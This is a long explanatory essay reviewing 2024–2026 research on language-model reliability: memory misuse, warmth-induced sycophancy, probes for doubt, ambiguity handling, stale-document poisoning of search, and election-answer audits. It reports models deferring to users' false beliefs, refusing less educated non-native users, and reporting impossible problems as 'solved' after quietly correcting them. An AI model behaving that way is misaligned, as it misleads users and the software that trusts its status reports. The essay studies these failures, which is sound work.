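Sometimes a model remembers something true about a user that doesn't belong in the answer. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) gives the example of a hotel recommendation that mentions the user's past interest in cosmetic surgery. Xiang and colleagues describe a user who likes concise writing but asks for help with a team report that has detailed requirements, so the preference doesn't apply.

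Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models on 200 cases of this kind, in which memories from one part of life are irrelevant to a question about another, and on 200 cases in which a stored belief might sway an objective answer. The median failure rates were 53% and 98%. These figures overstate the everyday risk, because the researchers used a search procedure to find cases that make models fail and counted a case as failed if any one of three answers was bad. The differences between models are more informative:

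| Model | Used irrelevant memories | Deferred to the user's beliefs | Failed to use helpful memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 88% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 100% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |

GPT-4o seems to misuse few irrelevant memories, but it also failed to use more than half of the helpful ones. Claude Opus 4.5 was best at using helpful memories and misused fewer irrelevant ones than Gemini 3 Pro, so better use of helpful memories doesn't have to mean more misuse of irrelevant ones.

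Crude remedies reduce one failure but increase the other. When Pulipaka and colleagues passed on only memories close enough in meaning to the question, a strict threshold cut the use of irrelevant memories from 50% to zero and deference to beliefs from 88% to 14%, but failures to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%. A filter of this kind may remove the memory of a user's peanut allergy when they ask for a satay recipe, because the allergy has little in common with the words "satay recipe".

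Xiang and colleagues found the same trade-off when they told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only when appropriate. The instruction made the model better at preferring evidence to a conflicting memory, by 32 points when it had the full dialogue, but worse at personal recommendations, by 13 to 21 points. Asking the model "Are you sure?" lowered its average score with every memory system they tried.

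### Training a model to be warm

A model can also become more agreeable through training, without any stored information about the user. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to sound warmer while preserving their content. They fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original on medical questions, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

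The warm models had higher error rates on all four tests, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap widened to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, and to 11.9 when the user mentioned feeling sad. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study (2026) gives the example of the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models reject it, but a warm model described coughing as an interesting response.

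Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to warmth, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better. The first version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), included this check for two models, and the published version added GPT-4o. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, with one exception, so they hadn't simply become less capable. Instructing a model to be warm, instead of fine-tuning it, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

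The rewritten replies may have differed from the originals in more than warmth. GPT-4o had instructions to keep the facts intact, but a warmer reply may contradict the user less firmly, and the fine-tuned models could have learned that too. Ibrahim and colleagues do not claim that every way of making a model warm has this drawback, and they suggest training on examples of friendly but honest disagreement.

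### Worse answers for some users

Personal information can also lower the quality of an answer when the user has expressed no belief. In the published version of their study, Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2026) put a short biography before multiple-choice questions and varied the person's education, English proficiency and country. The questions came from school science exams and a test of common misconceptions. The right answers were the same for everybody, so any consistent difference in answers between biographies was an error.

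Claude 3 Opus answered 95.6% of the science questions correctly when given no user biography. It scored 94.8% with a highly educated user from Iran and 91.7% with a less educated American, but only 69.3% with a less educated Iranian. GPT-4 stayed between 95% and 97% in the same comparison.

Some of Claude's lost accuracy came from refusals, which the study counts as failures. Across the experiments, Claude declined to answer less educated, non-native speakers almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when it was given no user biography. In one refusal, it said the terminology seemed to be outside the user's experience of life in a small village. Claude gave other people the answer, so it was not abstaining for the sensible reason that it didn't know.

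The biographies somewhat exaggerate the problem. The researchers had GPT-4 write many of them, with prompts for someone "very uneducated" who "speaks poor English", and they acknowledge that the results were caricatures. Few people introduce themselves to a chatbot this way, though a memory feature could build up a similar description over time.

The models in this study and the one on warmth all date from 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated either experiment on the leading models of 2026. The closest recent work on non-native English, *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026), tested 34 open-weight models on about 191,000 variants of real requests for writing help. The models' answers mirrored weak vocabulary and organisation, though not spelling mistakes, and the least fluent requests got noticeably worse answers. This suggests that answer quality is still unequal, but it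 doesn't show whether current models get more facts wrong for less fluent writers.

### One question with three profiles

In a hypothetical example, three people ask a chatbot whether a US citizen needs a visa for a ten-day holiday in Brazil. The first has an empty profile, the second has a relevant one and the third has a misleading one.

| Stored note | Good answer | Distorted answer |
|---|---|---|
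| None | Yes, an electronic visa, which costs 80.90 dollars. | |
| "Is taking her 15-year-old daughter, also a US citizen" | Yes, and so does your daughter, who also needs a birth certificate and an authorisation signed by both parents. | |
| "Went to Brazil in 2023 and needed only a passport" | Yes. The rule has changed since your trip in 2023. | No, your passport is enough, as it was last time. |

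All three good answers begin with "yes". The note about the daughter adds a detail specific to this family. In the distorted answer, however, the note about 2023 changes a fact that is the same for every US citizen. The model can still use the third note to explain why the user may be surprised.

A developer can turn this into a test by deciding in advance which parts of an answer may depend on the user. A note about the user's nationality should change the answer to "Do I need a visa?", but no note about the user should change the answer to "Do US citizens need a visa?" The developer then asks each question with and without a profile and counts how many wrong answers the profile corrects and how many right answers it spoils. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right without profiles and 78 with them, the difference is only 2, but the profiles could have corrected 8 answers and spoiled 10.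 Repeating each question several times shows how many of these changes are due to chance.

The test also needs questions unrelated to the profile. *OP-Bench* (2026) includes questions on topics outside a user's stored interests and counts any personal reference in the answer against the model. The test still needs some questions that require the profile, because otherwise a product could pass by never using it.

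A product's memory could apply the same distinction by recording who made a claim, when, and whether the assistant disagreed, so that "the user said in 2023 that no visa was needed" doesn't become "no visa is needed". Dates alone may not be enough. When the Mem0 memory system gave the small model Qwen3-8B only a user's updated preference, the model chose correctly in 53% of Xiang and colleagues' cases, but accuracy fell to 26% when Mem0 also supplied the old preference. Software that removes replaced entries before the model reads them would avoid that conflict.

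For questions with the same answer for everyone, the product could first generate an answer without the profile and then use the profile only to adjust the explanation. Jain and colleagues similarly suggest detecting sycophancy by comparing an answer with one produced without context. Answering in two steps would take extra computation, and the product would still have to recognise which questions depend on the user. A question about the safe dose of a painkiller looks general, but the answer may depend on kidney disease the user mentioned months ago.

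## Whether models can tell that an answer is doubtful, and whether they say so

Penalising errors, as Kalai and colleagues propose, can stop a model from guessing only if something inside the model differs between sound and doubtful answers. If a wrong answer arises in the same way as a right one, a person, a search or another program has to check it. Experiments suggest that whether there is a difference depends on the kind of error. Models detect unfamiliar names quite reliably, but show few signs of doubt about a wrong answer that they strongly associate with the subject.

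### How researchers measure doubt

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is, for example as a percentage. Users can do this with any chatbot, but the percentage is itself generated text and may be only weakly related to the answer's accuracy.

Another method is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy measures how much they differ in meaning, whatever their wording. As *HalluScan* (2026) describes the calculation, software puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, the entropy is

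$$H=-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Semantic entropy is zero when all the answers agree. The three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai form three groups, so $H=\ln 3\approx 1.10$, the highest possible value for three answers. But the entropy is also zero when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore describes semantic entropy as detecting only a subset of hallucinations.

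The third method looks inside the model. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's hidden state $h$. Researchers collect many answers, label each as right or wrong, and fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$\hat{p}=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

is high for wrong answers and low for right ones. (The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1.) A trained probe needs only one answer, but its builders need labelled examples and access to the model's internals.

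Researchers usually score such methods by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher doubt score than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, compared 16 methods on the same answers from four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the range of AUROC scores across the four models for question answering.

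| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Confidence the model states | 0.62–0.68 |
| Semantic entropy of five answers | 0.59–0.66 |
| Probability the model gives to "False" when asked about its own answer | 0.68–0.77 |
| Perplexity of the answer | 0.67–0.76 |
| SAPLMA, a probe trained on labelled answers | 0.74–0.81 |
| CCS, another method that uses hidden states | 0.54–0.62 |

SAPLMA did best of these, but it had the advantage of training on labelled answers to questions from the same datasets. Semantic entropy needs no training, and five answers may be too few for it. CCS did poorly even though it uses the model's internals, so access to them does not guarantee a good result. Even with an AUROC of 0.81, SAPLMA gives the right answer a higher doubt score than the wrong one in about one in five pairs of right and wrong answers.

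### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Some of the best evidence that models have an internal signal of doubt comes from questions about names. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, Anthropic researchers found that Claude declines to answer unfamiliar questions by default, but circuits that respond to known names can override this default, sometimes wrongly. Claude declined to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, a person the researchers had made up, but invented details about him when they artificially activated a signal of familiarity.

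*Do I Know This Entity?* reports a similar experiment using sparse autoencoders, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler patterns. Some of these patterns indicate whether the model recognises an athlete or a film. By strengthening them, the researchers made the model refuse questions about names it knew, or invent facts about names it would otherwise have refused to discuss, which shows that the patterns influence how the model answers.

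However, a model can have such a signal and hardly ever act on it. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) tested four Polish models on athletes, cities, writers and musicians, using 42 famous names, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones in each group. A probe trained on one group usually worked on the others too, with an average AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99. Even in the smallest model, the signal was about as strong as the test could measure. Yet in 2,520 answers about athletes, a third of whom didn't exist, the models refused twice and hedged once.

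Kalai and colleagues would predict this pattern in models that have learned to guess. It suggests that training could teach a model to use a signal it already has, but strengthening that signal may not be enough. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), a study of small Gemma models, one internal pattern both detected and controlled the format of an answer. For invented facts, the pattern that best detected the problem was not the one that controlled it, even though the models' internal activity separated obscure real names from common ones almost perfectly.

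*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) warns that a model that abstained whenever a name was unfamiliar would mostly withhold answers about little-known people and places, including answers it would have got right. The paper adds that anyone who can alter a model's internal activity can stop it from abstaining as easily as make it abstain.

### Wrong answers about familiar subjects

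A model can recognise a person's name and still get a fact about them wrong. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model completing a sentence about where someone was born. If the model has no information about Brenda Johnston, it may answer Portland. For Barack Obama, who was born in Honolulu, it may answer Chicago because his name and that city often appear together.

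They gave 12,293 such prompts to two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. To sort the wrong answers, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the answer and measured how much the model's probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as driven by an association with the name. Llama 3 made 1,406 errors of this kind and 7,381 others. The table shows how well three methods distinguished each kind of error from correct answers.

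| Method (Llama 3 8B) | Errors driven by an association | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Part of the gap arises because the researchers picked out the errors that most resembled correct answers in one respect, so we should expect these to be harder to detect. These errors still matter in practice because they concern subjects people often ask about. They made up 14% of Llama 3's answers about the most popular subjects and only 1% of those about the least popular.

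*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models on 2,925 questions about scientists and found that they made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. For one Claude setting, the error rate was 17% in those cases and 34% in the others. Fame alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the errors. The study attributes them to more specific associations, such as between a scientist and an institution or award, which can outweigh the detail in the question that should decide the answer. In the car wash error, a short distance similarly outweighed the need to bring the car.

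Kim and colleagues found a similar limit with methods that ask a model about its uncertainty. These methods were worse at detecting errors that persist however the question is worded than errors that disappear with some wordings.

Cheang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3 to decline 1,000 questions it had answered wrongly without being misled by a strong association, and to keep its answers to 1,000 it had answered correctly. On new questions, it declined 82% of those where it would have made the same kind of error, but only 28% of those where an association would have misled it. It also declined 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. When they trained it instead on errors driven by an association, it declined only 33% of new questions of that kind.

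Whether this is an improvement depends on how answers are scored. On the most popular subjects, Llama 3 had answered 52% of questions correctly and 48% incorrectly. If the refusal rates from the experiment applied there, it would answer 37% correctly and 16% incorrectly, and decline the rest. Its accuracy would fall by 15 points, but if each error lost it a point, its score would rise from 4 to about 20.

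### Facts that have changed since training

An outdated answer may appear thousands of times in a model's training data, so the model is unlikely to be unsure of it. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (May 2026) tests whether models carry a signal, separate from uncertainty, that a fact has changed.

The researchers wrote 3,511 questions, each about a particular year, on 1,342 facts about who heads a government, coaches a team, chairs an organisation or owns a company. They took the dates from Wikidata, a public database. They counted a fact as changed for a model if the right answer at the model's training cutoff differed from the one in April 2026. The six models had at most 9 billion parameters and cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024.

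For each model, they trained a "drift probe" on the hidden state at the start of its answer. They kept all questions about the same fact together, in either the training set or the test set, so the probe couldn't succeed by memorising facts. The year in a question could also give the answer away, because a question about 2026 is much more likely to concern a changed fact than one about 2012. The probes' AUROC was between 0.94 and 0.98 with all years included, but fell to between 0.80 and 0.93 with only the years after each model's cutoff, which is the fairer result.

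On the same questions, methods based on confidence, agreement or correctness had average AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.56, close to chance. The comparison is uneven because the researchers trained only the drift probe to find changed facts, while the other methods detect uncertain or wrong answers. Still, the results show that a confidence check will let many outdated answers through. An entropy threshold at the 80th percentile missed 55% of answers that were already out of date at the cutoff, and 31% of these answers had lower entropy than the median correct answer.

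It may seem odd that a model could carry information about a change that happened after its training data ended. The probe presumably picks up signs that a change is likely, and the most obvious one is how often the fact has changed before. To test this, the researchers calculated a simple risk score without using the model at all:

$$s=1-e^{-\rho t}$$

Here $\rho$ is the number of changes per year before the cutoff and $t$ is the number of years since then. For a club that changes its coach every two years on average, $\rho$ is 0.5, and three years after the cutoff the score is $1-e^{-1.5}$, or 0.78. On facts that had changed before, this formula reached an AUROC of 0.71, better than every method based on confidence or correctness, and the drift probe reached 0.91. On facts with no earlier change, the formula was no better than chance, but the probe still reached an AUROC of 0.78.

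The probe's score also depends on the model, not just the question. The researchers gave pairs of models identical questions about facts that had changed between the models' cutoffs. The probe for the model with the earlier cutoff gave the higher score in at least 97.5% of cases.

Another probe, tested on wrong answers about changed facts, separated names that had been right at some time before the cutoff from names that appeared nowhere in the records, with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.99. For the imaginary football club, that means telling the long-departed coach A from D, who never had the job. The test didn't include answers like B, who was still the coach at the cutoff. Some of the "invented" names may have been correct but missing from Wikidata, or the software may have failed to match them.

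A product could use the drift probe to decide which answers to look up. In a simulation, the researchers checked only the 20% of questions with the highest scores and counted how many of the outdated answers they caught:

| How they chose what to check | Outdated answers found |
|---|---|
| Drift probe | 63% |
| Formula based on past changes | 49% |
| Entropy of the first token | 45% |
| Probe trained to detect wrong answers | 29% |

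Choosing at random would find about 20%. The simulation assumed that every check returned the correct answer, which real searches don't.

These models are small and old compared with the leading ones of late 2026. Only the companies that hold the weights of models such as GPT-6.2 Astra could run the same test on those models. The main test covers only four kinds of fact. When the researchers extended it to 18 kinds and tested each with a probe trained on the other 17, the average AUROC was 0.82. The probe was also weaker on facts that rarely appear with a date in a large collection of training text.

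A probe can show that information is present in a model's hidden state, but not that the model uses it. The researchers think the models they tested don't use this information when answering. When they removed a related pattern from Llama 2's hidden states, none of its answers to 300 test questions changed. But the drift probe detects a different pattern, and the experiment doesn't show whether the models use that one.

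### Ambiguous questions and missing details

A model can also have good reason for doubt even when it knows all the relevant facts. "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014, and only the user knows which one they mean. The request is underspecified, meaning it lacks the information needed to determine a single right answer. A clarifying question could supply the missing detail.

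In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten models on 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. But when the models were asked to answer the same questions, more than 95% of responses typically contained a direct answer. The Claude models asked the most clarifying questions, but did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

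Adding Wikipedia passages made clarifying questions even rarer. The passages raised average accuracy on ambiguous questions from 46% to 55%, but they didn't help models recognise the ambiguity. Su and Cardie suspect that models treat a relevant passage as a sign that the question has an answer. A web search could therefore improve the sourcing of a chatbot's reply but make the chatbot less likely to check what the user meant.

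"Knowing" is a strong word for what these models did. Most also labelled many clear questions as ambiguous, and a model that labelled every question ambiguous would recognise 100% of the ambiguous ones. The instruction to answer the question may also have discouraged models from asking a question of their own. The models are old, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1 and including Claude 3.5 and Qwen2.5.

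*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, October 2026) suggests that the problem persists. The team tested three research agents, which are models that run many searches and write a long report with sources. They first studied two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and one of these agents, to see which details people leave out at first and add later. The most common were limits on the scope (45% of cases), technical terms (37%) and preferences about the answer (33%). The team then removed such details from the questions in three existing tests, for example by changing "NSAIDs" to "pain relievers".

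The reports covered less of what the original question asked for, often after just one detail was removed from it. But their citations supported their claims about as well as before. A reader who checked every source would find few problems, even if the report had answered a broader question than the one they had in mind.

Most often, the agents gave no sign of noticing that anything was missing. When they noticed, they usually stated an assumption and carried on instead of asking. Stating an assumption didn't seem to help. In three of four comparisons, the reports with a stated assumption lost more quality than the ones where the agent noticed nothing. This may be because agents tend to notice the most serious gaps, where any assumption is likely to be wrong.

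### Impossible problems reported as solved

Sometimes a model notices a flaw in a question, but its reply still hides it. *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested 14 models on 30 pairs of mechanics problems, also in autumn 2026. In each pair, one version could be solved and the other had a changed value or assumption that made it physically impossible, such as a load greater than the beam could bear. The models had to end each reply with the status "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt did not warn them that a problem might be flawed.

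GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each rejected all 30 impossible problems. Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 failed to reject the problem in 12 of their 90 replies. All 12 replies described the flaw, but in 11 the model then solved a corrected version and reported the original as "solved". An engineer who read the whole reply would see the correction, but software that read only the status would miss it. In five of the 11, the correction appeared only in the running text.

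Eight of the 12 involved problems in which a gauge reading contradicts the rest of the data. Ignoring the gauge is a natural way to resolve the contradiction, so these replies are less worrying than they sound. Older models made worse mistakes. Sonnet 5 rejected only three of the 30, and in 14 cases it ran a check that should have revealed the flaw but drew the wrong conclusion.

Yang and Wang then gave four models a different form, which replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of flaw and a reason. The table shows the results with the old form and the new one. Each model was tested on 30 pairs of problems except Sonnet 5, which has 16 because it reached a usage limit.

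| Model | Impossible problems rejected | Valid problems solved | Pairs with both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12 → 30 | 28 → 30 | 12 → 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 → 30 | 24 → 19 | 8 → 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27 → 30 | 29 → 25 | 26 → 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (16 pairs) | 0 → 15 | 11 → 7 | 0 → 7 |

This supports the idea that models often fail to report a flaw because of the required reply format, not because they can't find it. Changing the format, without any instruction to look for flaws, was enough to make Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 reject every impossible problem. The change may also have prompted some extra checking, since Opus 4.8 had not mentioned the flaw in most of the cases it first missed. But three of the four models solved fewer valid problems after the change, and Sonnet 5.5 had no overall gain.

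The results for Opus 5 need particular caution. It rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the impossible problems in three earlier runs with the old form, but only 12 in the run shown here. Yang and Wang couldn't tell whether Anthropic had changed the model in the meantime or its answers vary that much.

### When a question is worth asking

A chatbot that asked about every possible ambiguity would be tiresome. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a system that decides when to ask. REVOIR uses a language model to list what the user might mean and estimate how likely each possibility is. It then simulates the user's replies and asks a question only if the expected improvement in the answer outweighs the burden of asking.

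Suppose a chatbot is 90% sure that a traveller has a US passport. A right answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and asking a question subtracts 0.05 for the user's time and annoyance. Answering at once is worth 0.90 on average, while asking first is worth 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, so the chatbot should ask. If it were 97% sure, it should answer at once, because that would be worth 0.97 on average.

The result changes if the user can correct a wrong answer. If a correction also costs 0.05, answering at once is worth

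$$0.9\times 1+0.1\times(1-0.05)=0.995$$

which is better than asking. REVOIR made this adjustment in a test with ambiguous questions. When its simulated users could correct it, it asked fewer questions, and the total number of questions and corrections also fell. With the other methods, the total rose.

Asking more questions doesn't always bring better results. In a simulated kitchen task that involved cooking meals to suit a user's unstated preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users to learn from. That was about six percentage points more than a system that always asked, and 13 to 15 points more than a model fine-tuned to ask questions, which asked about five times as many as REVOIR.

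Longer reasoning didn't lead to better decisions about when to ask for clarification. GPT-5.4 mini asked very few clarifying questions at any reasoning effort above low. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the model used the extra reasoning to compose an answer, not to check whether it needed more information.

Language models played the users in these experiments, so nobody measured how annoyed real people would be. The test with ambiguous questions penalised messages only if they exceeded a set number of words, and the penalty then rose with length. Real people may object to a second question more than to a long first one. They also can't correct a mistake they don't notice. Someone who asked about *Annie* would probably spot an answer about the wrong film, but a traveller who got the visa rule for the wrong passport might not find out until they reached the airport.

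## Whether web search cures outdated answers

A web search corrects an outdated answer only if it finds a page with the current facts and the model relies on that page. This happens often enough to raise accuracy considerably on average, as the tests with search on and off showed. But old rules stay online long after they lapse. When the traveller in Chicago asks whether Americans need a visa for Brazil, a chatbot with web access can still give the old answer in several ways:

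1. The product doesn't search, so the model answers from its weights.
2. The search returns an old page, such as a travel guide from 2023, and misses the current one.
3. The model reads the old page but fails to see that the rule no longer applies.
4. The model would have given the current rule without a search, but it trusts the old page instead.

The last case is the most troubling, because the search itself causes the error.

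### Outdated documents against correct answers

In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) measured how often an outdated document turns a right answer into a wrong one. They used official sources to collect 317 questions whose correct answer had changed: 100 in law, 87 in medicine, 70 in platform policy and 60 in software. Medicine has many such reversals. Doctors once routinely prescribed beta blockers after a heart attack, even to patients whose hearts still pumped normally, but later guidance withdrew or narrowed that advice.

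For each question, the researchers prepared a one-line document with the old answer and a matching one with the new answer. They first asked each model the question without any document. They then added the outdated document and calculated the poisoning rate:

$$P=\frac{\text{answers right without the document but not with it}}{\text{answers right without the document}}$$

Questions that a model got wrong from the start therefore don't count against the document.

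The most detailed comparison used the medical questions and two small models. The neutral version of the document gave only a year and the recommendation. Other versions added a description of the document as the "most current" documentation, an instruction to follow it if it conflicted with the model's prior knowledge, or both.

| Prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral document | 30% | 37% |
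| Labelled "most current" | 34% | 61% |
| Neutral, with an instruction to follow it | 66% | 75% |
| Labelled "most current", with the instruction | 66% | 76% |

A single outdated line overturned about a third of the correct answers, and the instruction roughly doubled that share. The false label made a clear difference only for Qwen, and only without the instruction.

When the document contained the new recommendation, none of the six open models tested abandoned a correct answer, so they weren't simply confused by extra text. Each model gave the current answer to at least 86 of the 87 questions, and the document corrected 97% to 100% of the answers that had been wrong without it. These prompts included both the label and the instruction, so the results should be compared with the last row of the table. The models followed most of the outdated documents as well as nearly all the current ones.

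Larger models were no safer than smaller ones. The table shows poisoning rates by subject. The four open models were given the label and the instruction, and GPT-5.5 probably was too.

| Model | Medicine | Law | Platform policy | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 20% | 42% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 35% | 41% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76% | 62% | 54% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85% | 61% | 41% | 25% |
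| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 26% | 13% | 11% |

GPT-5.5 is the most striking case. Without a document, it gave the current answer to between 92% and 100% of the questions, depending on the subject, but outdated documents led it to abandon 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. Its figures for software and platform policy come from only 18 and 15 questions, so they are very rough.

### How reliable a search has to be

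We can use these rates to estimate when a search does more good than harm. Let $a$ be a model's accuracy without search, $P$ its poisoning rate and $q$ the share of searches that return only an outdated page. Suppose that a current page always leads to the right answer and that an outdated page never corrects a wrong one. Search then raises accuracy only if

$$q<\frac{1-a}{1-a(1-P)}$$

Llama 3.1 8B answered 64% of the medical questions correctly without search. With its poisoning rate of 30%, search would improve its accuracy as long as fewer than about 65% of searches returned only outdated pages. For GPT-5.5, which has an accuracy of 95% and a poisoning rate of 89%, that limit is about 5%. The limit is lower because GPT-5.5 has fewer wrong answers for search to correct and is more often misled by outdated pages.

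This estimate applies only to questions whose answer has changed, and it takes the poisoning rates at face value. The gains from search in *AusClinBench* are more reassuring about real searches.

### How closely the test resembles a real product

The instruction to follow the document is realistic for some products. A shop that builds a customer service chatbot has good reason to tell the model to prefer the shop's own documents, because they are probably a better source for its refund terms than the model's training. If one of those documents is out of date, the higher poisoning rates are relevant. But they partly measure instruction-following, since a model that repeats the old advice after such an instruction is doing what the developer asked.

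The neutral prompt more closely matches a general chatbot that searches the web. Ahmed and colleagues report results with that prompt only for the two small models, whose rates in law, software and platform policy ranged from 15% to 44%. We can't infer from these figures how often a leading model would give way to a page it happened to find.

The documents were also much simpler than web pages. A real search usually returns several pages, with addresses that show who published them, and the model may detect contradictions between them or search again. But a full page from a hospital or a ministry may influence the model more than a single unattributed line.

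### The same document before and after its rule expired

A document's advice from 2018 may have been correct in 2019 and wrong by 2026, so a good reader should follow it in 2019 but not in 2026. Ahmed and colleagues tested whether models do this, using 50 cases in which a rule was reversed and official sources show when the old rule ended. Each model saw the same document, question and two possible answers twice, first with a present date when the old rule still applied and then with one when it no longer did.

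Let $R_{\text{valid}}$ be the share of cases in which a model chose the old answer while it was still right, and $R_{\text{expired}}$ the share in which it chose that answer afterwards. The score is the difference:

$$G=R_{\text{valid}}-R_{\text{expired}}$$

As with the selectivity score for the car wash questions, a perfect model scores 1, and a model that always or never trusts the document scores 0.

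| Model | Dates only | End of validity stated in a sentence | End of validity stated in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The models hardly distinguished between the two situations when they had only the dates. Once the prompt stated when the old rule stopped applying, the large models switched to the current answer almost every time.

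The difficulty of the task partly explains the low scores in the first column. A model can't tell whether advice has lapsed just from knowing that the document dates from 2018 and that it is now 2026, because many rules from 2018 are still in force. It also has to know when the rule changed. If the end date is stated, the model only has to compare two dates. The researchers' analysis of the large models' internals is consistent with this explanation, since the components that helped apply the end date also helped compare ordinary dates and numbers.

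The near-perfect scores therefore show that large models can use a stated expiry date, but not that they can work one out. Most pages don't have one, because whoever wrote them didn't know how long the rule would last. To add one, website owners would have to go back and mark old pages as superseded, with the date of the change.

A model may be misled even by a document it suspects is out of date. In separate prompts, Ahmed and colleagues asked the two small models to label each medical document as current, superseded or uncertain. Llama labelled all 87 outdated documents as superseded, but also 39 current ones. When told to follow the outdated documents, it still failed 35 of the 53 questions it had answered correctly without them. Llama behaved like the models that could recognise an ambiguous question but answered it anyway.

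### Putting newer pages first

Another remedy is to keep outdated pages from reaching the model. Ahmed and colleagues tested a re-ranker, software that reorders search results before the model reads them. It gives each document a score:

$$s=0.5\,c+0.5\,r+0.1\,m$$

Here $c$ measures how closely the document matches the question in meaning, and $r$ runs from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest. The last term, $m$, is 1 if the text states that one piece of guidance has replaced another, and 0 otherwise.

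The researchers gave the re-ranker one current and two outdated documents per question. When the dates were correct, it lowered poisoning in all four combinations of model and subject:

| Model and subject | Ranked by meaning only | With the re-ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, law | 64% | 54% |
| GPT-4o, law | 70% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, medicine | 61% | 56% |
| GPT-4o, medicine | 62% | 53% |

More than half of the answers were still wrong. The gains nearly disappeared when the documents had no dates. When the dates were wrong, the re-ranker never put the current document first.

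The scoring can favour outdated information even when the dates are correct. Suppose a collection covers 2023 to 2026 and contains a Brazilian government page from 2025 with the new visa rule and a travel blog from 2026 that repeats the old one. If both have a $c$ of 0.8 and an $m$ of 0, the blog scores 0.90 and the government page 0.73, because the blog is newer.

### Election rules in ten American states

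Audits of deployed models show how often answers are outdated when the search engine, rather than a researcher, chooses the pages. In June 2026, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni collected 2,400 answers about American elections for *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation. They put 20 questions for each of ten states to six models, in English and Spanish, with web search available. Fifteen were ordinary voter questions, such as when to post a ballot, and five contained or hinted at disputed claims, for example about fraud.

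Of the English answers to ordinary questions, 71% were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete or unclear, 6% were outdated and 6% were inaccurate in some other way. In Spanish, only 55% were accurate and complete. Search therefore doesn't prevent every outdated answer, but such answers were a small share of the total, even though the researchers chose states partly because their rules had recently changed.

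The mistakes may have come from different steps. Answers without citations were much worse than the rest. Only a third were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were. De la Fuente and colleagues think the model had probably not searched in these cases. In 36 answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote as if it were the 2025 election cycle, so it may also have searched for the wrong year.

In Arizona, the models seem to have had trouble finding the right page. If the signature on a postal ballot doesn't match the one on record, the voter has a few days to confirm it. Five of the six models gave the old deadline of five business days after the election, which would have been Tuesday 10 November in 2026. The correct deadline was five calendar days, Sunday 8 November, so a voter who relied on one of these answers could have been two days late. No model got more than 70% of the Arizona questions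 fully right, and the gap between the best and the worst was fairly small. De la Fuente and colleagues take this as a sign that current information was hard for all the models to find.

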